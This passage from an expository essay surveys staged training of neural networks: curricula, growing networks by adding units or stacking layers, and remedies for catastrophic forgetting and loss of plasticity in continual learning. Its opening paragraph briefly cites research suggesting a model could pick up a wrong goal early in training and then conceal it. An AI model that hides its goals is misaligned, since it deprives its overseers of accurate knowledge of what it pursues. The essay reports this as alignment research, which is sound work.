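*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested part of this idea. It reports that models given suitable material about AI during pretraining scored better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The benefit was still substantial after post-training. The paper also suggests, but leaves for later work, that a model that begins post-training with roughly the right values may be less likely to pick up a wrong goal early on and then conceal it. These results support including such material in pretraining, but they don't test the rest of Aydin and colleagues' programme, such as the first-person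 rewriting or the scaffolded order.

Developers could also add the material between pretraining and the later stages. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) sets up this comparison for three existing models. Each receives between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents about the desired facts, rules or motives, mixed in equal parts with ordinary pretraining text. After the later training, the models learn a specific task meant to bring out whatever motivation the documents instilled. Varying the amount is a good way to find out how much early material a model needs. But every model has already finished pretraining, so the design can't test whether values must be present from the first token.

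In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump propose adding explicit rules that a computer can check. They demonstrate this with a short program that compares possible actions, starting with the most important rule. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth breaks the rule against endangering life, which has priority 100, while lying breaks the rule of truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore ranks lying higher, without a special exception. Some rules are strict, and the program rejects an action that breaks one if another available action breaks none of them. If two actions break the same number of rules at every priority level, the program reports that the rules don't decide between them.

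Drechsler and Plump want to turn such undecided cases into progressively harder lessons for a model, but they have not yet trained one. The program also depends on a person or another system to judge correctly whether an action endangers life or counts as manipulation. It currently chooses among finished options, which is close to the "post-hoc governor" that they say formal rules must not become. It shows that the rules can be written down and applied consistently, but it does not yet show whether a model taught with them early would follow them.

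### When order matters

Teaching order makes little difference when the full mixture already contains the easy steps, the labels are accurate and training lasts long enough. An order of learning then emerges without being imposed, and a trainer's effort is probably better spent on what the mixture contains. The evidence for this is strongest for photographs and small artificial languages.

With a limited budget, easy-first training can save time. For a large language model, this may be worth a great deal of money even if a longer run without the curriculum would have reached the same result. A developer can test whether it would have by letting the run without the curriculum continue. If that run catches up, the curriculum saved time, and if it levels off at a worse result, the order changed what the model was able to learn.

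Teaching order is essential when the full task gives no usable signal until the learner knows part of the answer, or when an early stage leaves out something the network can't learn later. Rohde and Plaut's disconnected clauses come close to the first case, and exclusive-or and the blurred pictures are examples of the second. The second is the greater worry for someone building a general system in stages, because a network can pass every test of its early lessons while learning the wrong rule from them.

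## Can a network be enlarged while it learns?

Elman's second method left the language unchanged and let the network's memory grow. A trainer can go further by adding units or layers partway through training. A small network takes less compute to train, and if a larger one inherits what it has learned, only the last part of training requires the larger network's compute. The larger network can also compute things that the smaller one can't, as Ren and colleagues proved for depth. It is less clear whether growing a network gives it abilities it would lack if it had started at full size.

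### One unit at a time

Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, wanted to cure what they called the moving target problem. In ordinary training all the weights change at once, so each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) has to find a useful role while the other units are still changing theirs. Their method adds hidden units singly:

1. Connect the inputs directly to the outputs and train those connections until the error stops falling.
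2. Create a candidate unit that receives all the inputs and the responses of any existing hidden units, but doesn't yet affect the answer.
3. Adjust the candidate's incoming weights so that its response varies as closely as possible with the remaining error.
4. Connect the candidate to the outputs, freeze its incoming weights permanently, and retrain all the connections to the outputs.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the error is small enough.

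In step 3 the trainer maximizes

S = Σ_o | Σ_p (V_p − V̄)(E_p,o − Ē_o) |

where *V_p* is the candidate's response to example *p*, *E_p,o* is the error at output *o* on that example, and a bar marks an average over the examples.

For the exclusive-or function from Elman's example of a failed start, a simple additive output without hidden units can do no better than answer ½ every time. Its errors are then ½, −½, −½ and ½ for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A candidate unit that copies the first input has an *S* of 0 and would not help, while one that responds only to 11 has an *S* of ½. With this second unit in place, the network can get all four cases right by adding the two inputs and subtracting twice the unit's response.

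In Fahlman and Lebiere's main test, the network had to learn which of two interlocking spirals each of 194 points belonged to. All 100 runs succeeded, taking 1,700 passes through the data on average and adding between 12 and 19 hidden units. The best earlier result with standard training took 20,000 passes. The difference in arithmetic steps was greater, about 19 million compared with 1.1 billion. But this artificial puzzle is unusually hard for ordinary training, so the same gain is unlikely on most practical problems.

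The method also learned the parity of eight inputs in 357 passes, compared with about 2,000 for standard training. This task was much easier than the hidden parities that Barak and colleagues studied, because there were no irrelevant inputs to rule out.

Freezing keeps old features intact when the data change, but it also stops them from adapting as the network grows. The first hidden unit learns to correct the errors of a network with no other hidden units, and its incoming weights can't change even if the finished network would work better with that unit in a different role.

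### Copying units and inserting layers

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) enlarges networks without freezing any weights. Its method is function-preserving growth, in which the larger network starts out computing exactly what the smaller one did, and so begins training with the smaller network's skill.

To widen a layer, the trainer duplicates a hidden unit with its incoming weights and gives each copy half of the original outgoing weight *v*. If the original unit outputs 3 for some input and *v* is 0.8, it contributes 2.4 to the next layer. After the split, each copy outputs 3 through a weight of 0.4, so together they still contribute 2.4.

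The extra unit adds nothing until something separates it from the original, because the two copies receive equal gradients and stay identical. The same happens in wide networks that inherit saddle points from narrower ones. Chen and colleagues separate the copies by adding a little random noise to the new unit's weights, which slightly changes the network's output. The noise is unnecessary if the training method already switches units off at random.

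To deepen a network, the trainer inserts a layer that initially passes its input on unchanged. With ReLU units, this takes a weight of 1 from each unit to its counterpart and 0 everywhere else, because a second ReLU doesn't change the output of the first. The same weights don't work with logistic units, which turn 0 into 0.5 and 0.5 into about 0.62. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to its input, so a new layer whose final weights are zero has no effect at first.

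Chen and colleagues tested widening on Inception, an image-classifying network. They started from a version with about 30 per cent of the usual weights in most layers. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps, while a full-size network with random starting weights took about 5 million to match it. This comparison assumes the narrow network already exists, so it leaves out the steps needed to train it. Chen and colleagues concluded that a network's size determines the accuracy it can reach, and that growth only gets it there sooner. They also grew a larger network that set a new record of 78.5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image test, but they didn't have the resources to train one of that size from scratch for comparison.

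Copying can also turn an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The trainer makes the experts by copying one trained block several times. The copies can then diverge during further training, because the router sends them different tokens and they receive different gradients.

### Stacking trained layers

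The most successful method for language models is a cruder one called progressive stacking, which Linyuan Gong and colleagues introduced in 2019. The trainer copies the whole trained network and places the copy on top of the original, so that three layers become six and then twelve. This doesn't preserve the network's function, because the signal now goes through the same layers twice and the output changes.

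In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues compared the main ways of growing a language model. They trained models of 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged them to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. In total, this took as much computing as training a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how much faster or slower each method was than training from scratch.

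| Source of the new weights | Adding layers | Widening layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | 49.1% faster | 0.7% slower |
| A learned mapping from trained weights | 48.6% faster | 15.4% slower |
| Zeros | 46.6% faster | 17.9% slower |
| Random values | 25.7% slower | 13.8% slower |

A run that is 49 per cent faster uses about a third less computing to reach the same loss. Copying layers worked best even though it changes the network's output, while copying units, which preserves the output, saved no computing. The widened model did slightly better when Du and colleagues mixed random values into the copied weights, at a noise level of 20 per cent. Preserving the output therefore matters less than Chen and colleagues' argument suggests, at least for language models that are trained for a long time after being enlarged.

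Copying layers helps only after they have had some training. Stacking untrained layers was no better than ordinary training, but stacking them after 1 billion tokens of training already made a clear difference. Starting with a quarter to a half of the final depth worked best, and starting with a single layer was worse than not growing at all. Adding more stages did not help, and a model that doubled in depth twice scored 2.4 points lower on average than one that reached the same depth in one step.

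The gains persisted in larger models. A stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a standard one reached after 300 billion. In a long run of a 410-million-parameter model, the speed-up fell from 53 per cent at 400 billion tokens to 31 per cent at 700 billion. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to this run and expect some benefit to remain after 8 trillion tokens, but that is more than ten times as many tokens as they trained on.

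### FLM-101B

In *FLM-101B*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) used function-preserving growth to train a language model with more than 100 billion parameters on a budget of $100,000. They believed it was the first attempt to grow a model of that size from scratch.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 245 billion | 9.6 |
| 51 billion | 40 billion | 5.4 |
| 101 billion | 27 billion | 6.5 |

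Training was stable throughout, and the loss fell more steeply after each enlargement. The whole run took 21.5 days, and Li, Yao and colleagues estimated that training a model with 101 billion parameters from the start would have taken 76.7 days. Their estimate is roughly the time needed to process all 312 billion tokens at the speed of the last stage. But the grown model was at full size for less than a tenth of its training data, so the 72 per cent saving in time probably produced a weaker model than full-size training on the same tokens would have.

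Nobody trained a model at full size from the start for comparison. On four standard English tests, FLM-101B averaged 43.9 per cent. GLM-130B, an earlier model of similar size, averaged 48.1 but used about seven times as much computing for its English training. Meta's Llama with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.7 and used less than twice as much computing as FLM-101B. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, FLM-101B scored 28.3. The run shows that enlarging a model during training is practical at this size, but training a small model for longer was a better use of a similar amount of computing.

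### Do the savings last?

People training a model usually make the steps of gradient descent smaller towards the end of a run, and the model performs best only after this reduction is complete. This can make any supposedly faster method look better than it is. Suppose a grown model and a standard model train for the same number of steps, but the grown model finishes in 24 hours because its early steps took less computation, while the standard model needs 36. At hour 24 the standard model's steps are still large, so a comparison then understates how well it can perform. A fair test gives the standard model a schedule that also finishes at hour 24.

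Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *No Train No Gain* with two older types of language model, BERT and T5, on budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single processor. On a collection of written instructions, the stacked T5 scored 38.9 after 6 hours and the standard one 34.2. With 12 hours the scores were 39.2 and 38.3, and with 24 hours the standard model was slightly ahead, 39.5 to 38.9. The stacked models still had a lower training loss, but the gap had almost closed by 24 hours. These were small models and short runs, so stacking could keep helping for much longer in a large model.

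Du and colleagues' longer experiments don't settle the matter, because their speed-ups compare unfinished models. The researchers planned very long runs and stopped them whenever other work needed the computers, so neither the grown nor the standard models completed the reduction in step size. A developer would want to know the difference between finished models.

Li, Fung and Huang (2024) report a negative result in *On the Effectiveness of Incremental Training of Large Language Models*. They built a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters in 4, 8 or 12 stages. At each stage they added new layers with random weights, trained only those layers, and then trained all the layers together. After using as much computing as a standard model trained for 10,000 steps, all the staged models had a higher loss and a lower score on a test of common sense than the standard model. The four-stage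 model eventually caught up, but only with far more computing.

This result is evidence against one form of staged training, but not against stacking. Du and colleagues also found that adding layers with random weights slowed training, while adding copies of trained layers sped it up. Freezing probably made the result worse, because the older layers couldn't adjust to the new ones. Barak and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they trained a deep network on parity one layer at a time.

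### Better reasoning at the same loss

*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that grown models can be better at some tasks even when their loss is no lower. Its method, MIDAS, copies a block of layers from the middle of the network, because the first and last layers tend to have special roles. A 24-layer model starts with four layers and gains four more at each of five enlargements. Training steps are divided among the six stages in the ratio 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, so the average depth is about 19.4 layers. Since the compute per step is roughly proportional to depth, training is about 24 per cent faster than with 24 layers throughout.

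The grown and standard models trained on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order. Each pair in the table lists the standard model's result first, and every column except the loss gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Loss | Facts from memory | Questions about a supplied text | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.996, 2.009 | 13.2, 11.7 | 33.3, 36.3 | 23.5, 29.0 |
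| 2 billion | 1.926, 1.929 | 15.2, 15.7 | 39.1, 40.2 | 27.1, 38.2 |
| 8 billion | 1.841, 1.844 | 21.1, 21.8 | 39.6, 40.0 | 34.9, 43.1 |

The advantage is largest in mathematics and close to zero for memorized facts. Saunshi and colleagues also tested the models on chains of assignments, such as finding *n* when *y* is 7, *q* equals *y* and *n* equals *q*. On chains with two such links, both kinds of model did no better than chance. After further training on 64 examples, the grown model scored more than 20 percentage points higher than the other.

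Copying layers may lead a network to repeat a useful operation. In Saunshi and colleagues' grown models, the copied blocks still had very similar weights at the end of training. The grown models therefore resemble looped models, which apply one block of layers several times with the same weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) finds that looped models have a similar advantage in reasoning, but describes the cause as an open question. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the later layers of standard models tend to contribute little new computation, while those of grown models remain useful.

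*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison, between three 36-layer models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard model with 3 billion parameters, one grew from four layers to 36, and one looped a block of eight layers twice, so it had only 28 distinct layers. The grown model used 26 per cent less computation than the standard one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored about 7 percentage points higher when the prompt included eight worked examples. The looped model also beat the standard one, but its lead nearly disappeared with eight examples.

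Growth also spread induction heads, which continue a pattern found earlier in the text. Kapl and colleagues traced the strongest induction heads in the grown model back through training. Most descended from heads that already worked this way when the network was shallow, and copying layers had multiplied them. Disabling induction heads harmed the grown model more than the standard one. An early skill had therefore become part of the later network's structure, which is the goal of building in stages.

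However, the grown model predicted worse than the standard one at the start of each passage, where it had little earlier text to draw on. A similar trade-off appeared in small networks that learned to label handwritten characters and could either memorize the labels or read them from examples in the prompt. The grown network kept more of its ability to use the examples than a standard 12-layer network did, but it memorized less.

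None of this shows an ability that only growth can produce. When Kapl and colleagues changed the labels in every prompt, so that memorizing was useless, the grown network learned to use the examples earlier than the standard 12-layer one. But a four-layer network that never grew also learned early, and by a million steps all of them were almost perfect. In the language models, the differences are of degree, and looped models, whose size is fixed, share some of the advantage. Growth has reduced the compute needed for training and has made models somewhat better at reasoning for a given loss. To find out whether the reasoning benefit is permanent, researchers would have to train a standard model until its reasoning scores stopped rising, then compare it with a grown one.

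### Networks that develop from a program

In all these methods, a person decides when to enlarge the network and by how much, whereas an organism grows its brain without a builder. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so it must encode rules for growing them. Neural developmental programs imitate this by giving every unit a copy of the same small program, which uses signals from neighbouring units to determine whether the unit should divide and what it should connect to. The trainer or an evolutionary search improves this program.

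Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, argue for a broader change. They compare current machine learning to the dominant twentieth-century account of evolution, which explained adaptation by gradual statistical shifts in a population and largely left out how organisms develop. In their view, machine learning likewise relies on small adjustments to a large network without organized parts. They think this is why new learning destroys old knowledge and why engineers can't understand or modify what the network has learned.

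Erden and Faltings draw three principles from developmental biology. Regulatory connections let one part switch another on or off. Somatic variation and selection means a single body produces many variants, such as surplus nerve connections, and keeps those that work. Weak linkage means parts influence each other through simple signals, so one can change without forcing changes in the rest. They present two learning systems based on these principles and claim theoretical guarantees for both.

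Forgetting is a real problem, but the analogy with evolution can't show that developmental principles are the right solution. Experiments with developmental programs have mostly involved small networks and simple tasks, and nobody appears to have grown a language model with billions of parameters this way. Stacking has a far stronger record, although it takes almost nothing from biology beyond the general idea of growth.

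### Why the leading models are not known to be grown

Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers had not widely adopted growth, and that they knew of only one large language model, FLM-101B, whose developers had used it to speed up training. Leading developers publish little about their training, so some may have used it since.

A saving of a quarter or a third is worth a great deal on an expensive run, but the evidence for it comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and often from unfinished training. Developers can use established scaling laws to choose a standard model's size and how much data to train it on. For a grown model they must also choose when to enlarge it and by how much, and Du and colleagues offered only rough rules for this. Growth also complicates the engineering, since Li, Yao and colleagues had to divide the work among their processors differently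 at each size. A mistake at any enlargement could cost more than the method saves.

The case for growth is stronger when the builder doesn't know the final size in advance. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a system that keeps learning for years accumulates experience, so a small network may suit it at first and a much larger one later. Training a new network from scratch each time would mean going back over all the earlier experience. AGI must by definition go on learning new tasks, so it may well face this problem. Enlarging the network would give it room for new skills but wouldn't by itself protect the skills it already has, because training continues to adjust the old weights.

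## Can a new stage be added without undoing earlier ones?

A network that learns tasks in sequence often forgets the earlier ones quickly and almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens even in a linear model with two weights, which also illustrates what the main remedies can and can't do.

### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, so its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. If both weights start at zero, training on A raises them equally until each reaches 1, which solves the task.

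The trainer then switches to B alone. The second input is now 0, so *w*₂ has no effect on the output and training doesn't change it. The first weight rises to 3. The weights (3, 1) solve B, but they give 4 for A.

The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model has enough capacity. It forgets A only because B's examples don't require a lower *w*₂. By contrast, if a single weight is trained to equal 1 and then −1, no value can satisfy both tasks.

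The damage depends on the order of the tasks. If training starts from zero with B, the weights go to (3, 0). Training on A then moves them to (2.5, −0.5), so B's answer is wrong by only 0.5. The damage also depends on how much the inputs overlap. If B's input were (1, −1), training on it would raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, and A's answer would stay at 2. But a builder can't simply avoid overlap, because overlap also lets an old skill help with a new one.

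### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They took the idea from studies of mice. Learning a skill strengthened some connections in the mice's brains, and these stayed strong while the mice learned other things. When experimenters erased the strengthened connections, the mice lost the skill.

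While the network learns B, the method minimizes

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (w_i − w*_A,i)²

where *L_B* is the loss on B and *w**_A,i is the value that weight *i* had after learning A. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back to its old value. *F_i* sets the stiffness of the spring and estimates how sharply A's loss rises when that weight moves. The trainer chooses *λ*, the overall strength of the protection.

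In the two-weight model both of A's inputs are 1, so both values of *F* are 1. With the usual squared loss and *λ* = 1, training minimizes

½(3 − w₁)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

Nothing pulls *w*₂ away from 1, and *w*₁ settles halfway between 1 and 3. The result is (2, 1), which gives 3 for A and 2 for B, so both answers are wrong by 1. Changing *λ* only moves error from one task to the other, because A's error, 2/(1 + *λ*), and B's error, 2*λ*/(1 + *λ*), always add up to 2.

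The method fails here because it protects each weight separately. A's answer doesn't change if *w*₁ rises and *w*₂ falls by the same amount, but the method penalizes both changes. With a penalty that accounted for pairs of weights, ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)², training would reach (3, −1). But that penalty would need a number for every pair, or a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights.

Large networks are more favourable than this example because they usually have many solutions to each task, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on one for B lying close to the old solution for A. Suppose the model gains a third weight, starting at 0, whose input is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. The three ways of training on B now give different results:

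| Training on B | Final weights | Answer to A (target 2) | Answer to B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Equal protection for every weight | (1.67, 1, 0.67) | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 |

The new weight doesn't affect A, so its *F* is 0 and training can change it freely. Growth alone is not enough. In the first row, the spare weight was available, but unprotected training also changed an old weight.

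Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned to read handwritten digits repeatedly, each time with the pixels shuffled in a new way. Without protection, the network forgot the earlier versions. Protecting all its connections equally preserved the first version but left too little freedom to learn the second. Their method let the network learn many versions in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment in a paper with the same title and also found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

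Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained a single network on ten Atari video games in turn. They scored each game from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better. With ordinary training, the total over ten games stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With their method, it learned several. But the network also returned to each game more than once, kept a short-term memory of recent play in each, and had a few weights reserved for each game, so the experiment shows that the combination works but not how much the springs contributed.

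### Replay

A trainer who still has A's examples can mix them into the lessons on B, which is called replay. In the two-weight model, suppose the trainer alternates between the tasks and continues each lesson until its answer is right:

| Lesson just finished | Weights | Answer to A (target 2) | Answer to B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
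| A | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |
| A | (2.75, −0.75) | 2 | 2.75 |

Each lesson still damages the other task, but the damage halves every round and the weights approach (3, −1). Replay finds the joint solution because the old examples, unlike the springs, show which combinations of changes leave A intact.

Replaying old examples requires a store that grows with the number of tasks, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered impractical when there are many tasks. Training time grows too. If each of 100 tasks takes one unit of training, and the trainer repeats all the earlier tasks whenever a new one arrives, the total is 5,050 units instead of 100. Trainers can save time by replaying only a sample, but the sample may leave out a rare skill.

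### Separate modules

Another approach is to give every task its own weights. Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new network for each task and freeze the earlier ones. Extra connections let the new network use what the old ones compute. In the example, the old network keeps its weights of (1, 1), so its performance on task A doesn't change. It gives 1 for B's input, so the new network only has to learn to add the missing 2.

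However, the system grows with every task. If each new network connects to all the earlier ones, 10 tasks need 45 sets of connections and 100 tasks need 4,950. The system must also be told or infer which task it faces, because the input (1, 0) gives 1 in the old module and 3 in the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari system had to infer which game it was playing, and giving it the game's identity improved its scores only modestly, so inferring the task may be manageable when the tasks look very different. A general system also faces tasks that fit none of its modules. And because the old modules are frozen, later learning can't improve them.

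Developers of language models often use a lighter version called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze the model and train two thin tables of numbers, whose product they add to one of the model's large tables of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two thin tables of width 8 together contain about 0.4 per cent as many numbers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that no reasonable number of notes would turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. The original weights stay the same, but the addition affects all the model's answers while it is switched on, so the model can still get worse at tasks it learned earlier.

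### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills but get worse at learning new ones. This loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, and none of the remedies above addresses it directly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

Their main test used photographs from ImageNet. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, then did the same for thousands of other pairs, one after another. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores on new pairs meant the network was learning less well. On early pairs it got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th pair it did about as well as a linear network, or worse, at every step size the researchers reported.

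In another test, a network began with five classes of picture and gained five more at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, which means the earlier stages had helped. A test that stopped at 30 classes would have favoured training in stages. After 40 classes, however, the staged network did worse than the one trained from scratch, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting does not explain the decline, because the network kept training on all the old classes.

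The most severe case was a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The task had not changed, but the ant's data kept changing because a learner's own behaviour determines what it experiences. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already found that programs that cycle through a series of Atari games lose the ability to learn to play them well.

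In the failing networks, many units had become inactive and others nearly identical. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 for every input also has a slope of 0, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Loss of plasticity therefore seems to require nonlinearity, although forgetting doesn't. The two-weight linear model can learn its thousandth task as fast as its first, and *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity either.

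Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during training. It keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At intervals it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the network's output. It exempts new units from replacement for a period, since they would otherwise have the lowest scores and be replaced again immediately. In the 100-class test, replacing about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512 was enough to remove the deficit entirely.

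A simpler remedy, weight decay, also preserved plasticity over at least 5,000 pairs of pictures. Some popular techniques, including the Adam training method, made the loss of plasticity worse. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a steady source of random variation to keep learning, but their success with weight decay suggests that randomness is not always necessary.

The experiments did not include large language models, because a systematic study would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each. In the tests with shuffled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some, so it is unclear how soon loss of plasticity would limit a language model.

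### What fine-tuning does to language models

Forgetting is well documented in language models. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on Natural Questions, a standard general-knowledge test. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71 per cent after low-rank adaptation. Training repeatedly on a narrow set of facts is probably a severe case, but it shows that teaching a model a few new facts can greatly reduce its ability to answer other questions.

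Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites several studies in which greater size and more pretraining made models more robust, while Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models forget more.

How much a model forgets when it learns a new skill depends heavily on the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, with reinforcement learning on answers that the model produces itself. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated skills. Because forgetting also depends on each method's settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs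 each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping the old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the old scores sharply even for small gains.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

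KL = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *π*(*y*) is the probability after training.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. The original model gives one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. Training can make it right 99 per cent of the time while keeping the five-to-one ratio between the acceptable answers, which gives a divergence of about 1.2. If the training examples always use the less likely answer, the model may end up giving that answer 98 per cent of the time and the other answer 1 per cent of the time. It is still right 99 per cent of the time, but the divergence is about 3.2. Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution with the lower divergence because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives.

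A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small network that sorted images, and 71 per cent in the language models. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement did as well as reinforcement learning itself. The advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give, and a trainer can get it with either method by choosing the examples well.

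This result is useful for building in stages because a trainer can measure the divergence on the new task without the old data. But the experiments added one skill to a finished model, while a staged programme might add hundreds, and small losses could accumulate. Keeping the divergence small can also conflict with learning the next skill, because a model that learns only from its own answers can't begin to learn a skill if it almost never produces a correct answer. Supplied examples can start the learning, but they also tend to move the model furthest. Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* describes a compromise called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which one model acts as both teacher and student, and the student learns from answers it generates itself. This method retains more than ordinary fine-tuning but needs more computation.

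### Memory without retraining the whole model

A language model can also learn from text in its context, without any change to its weights. This can't erase anything stored in the weights, but what the model has learned disappears when the session ends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs, then became good after he rewrote one of its paragraphs and showed it the result. The model lost this understanding of his style when the session ended.

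Developers have therefore made the text window longer and given models external notes. According to Transformer, several models accept 1 to 2 million tokens, the upper end of which is about 25 novels. Retrieval systems go further by looking up passages in a database as needed. Both work well for facts, but Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played. Even in programming, where text is most useful, he found that a coding assistant would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

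Some newer designs restrict learning to part of the network. Google's Titans, from December 2024, keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives unexpected input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this idea by having different parts of the model learn at different speeds. Fast-changing parts deal with the immediate context, slower ones store more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and found details in long passages better than several rival designs. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thinks spreading updates over time can reduce interference with earlier learning, but says these results don't solve forgetting.

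Lin and colleagues gave their model a large table of memory slots and had it read only a few of them for each token. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that the model read much more often for those facts than for ordinary text. The model learned as many new facts as it did under ordinary fine-tuning, but its score on Natural Questions fell by 11 per cent instead of 89 per cent. This has the same effect as the spare weight in the three-weight model, because most old knowledge doesn't depend on the slots that change. Facts are a favourable case, though, because they are largely independent of one another, while a new skill such as algebra has to connect with much of what the model already knows.

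### Is continual learning a main obstacle to AGI?

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skills over time without losing earlier ones. In June 2025 Patel called its absence from language models a "huge huge problem". In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and a model that can't do this will not replace them, however clever it is. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

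Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed in an interview with Patel that November. He argued that people lack most knowledge and "rely on continual learning", so it is a mistake to think of AGI as a finished mind that can already do everything. He expects to build something like a very able 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

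Two people at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that developers pay for special training in skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this effort would be wasted if models could soon learn on the job, and that if they couldn't, AGI would not be close. The claim about wasted effort is too strong, as he partly concedes, because it may be more efficient to teach a common skill once and copy it to every user than to have each copy of the model learn it separately. His argument works better for skills specific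 to one workplace. His example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. Developers could train a model for this task, but not for every such task in every laboratory.

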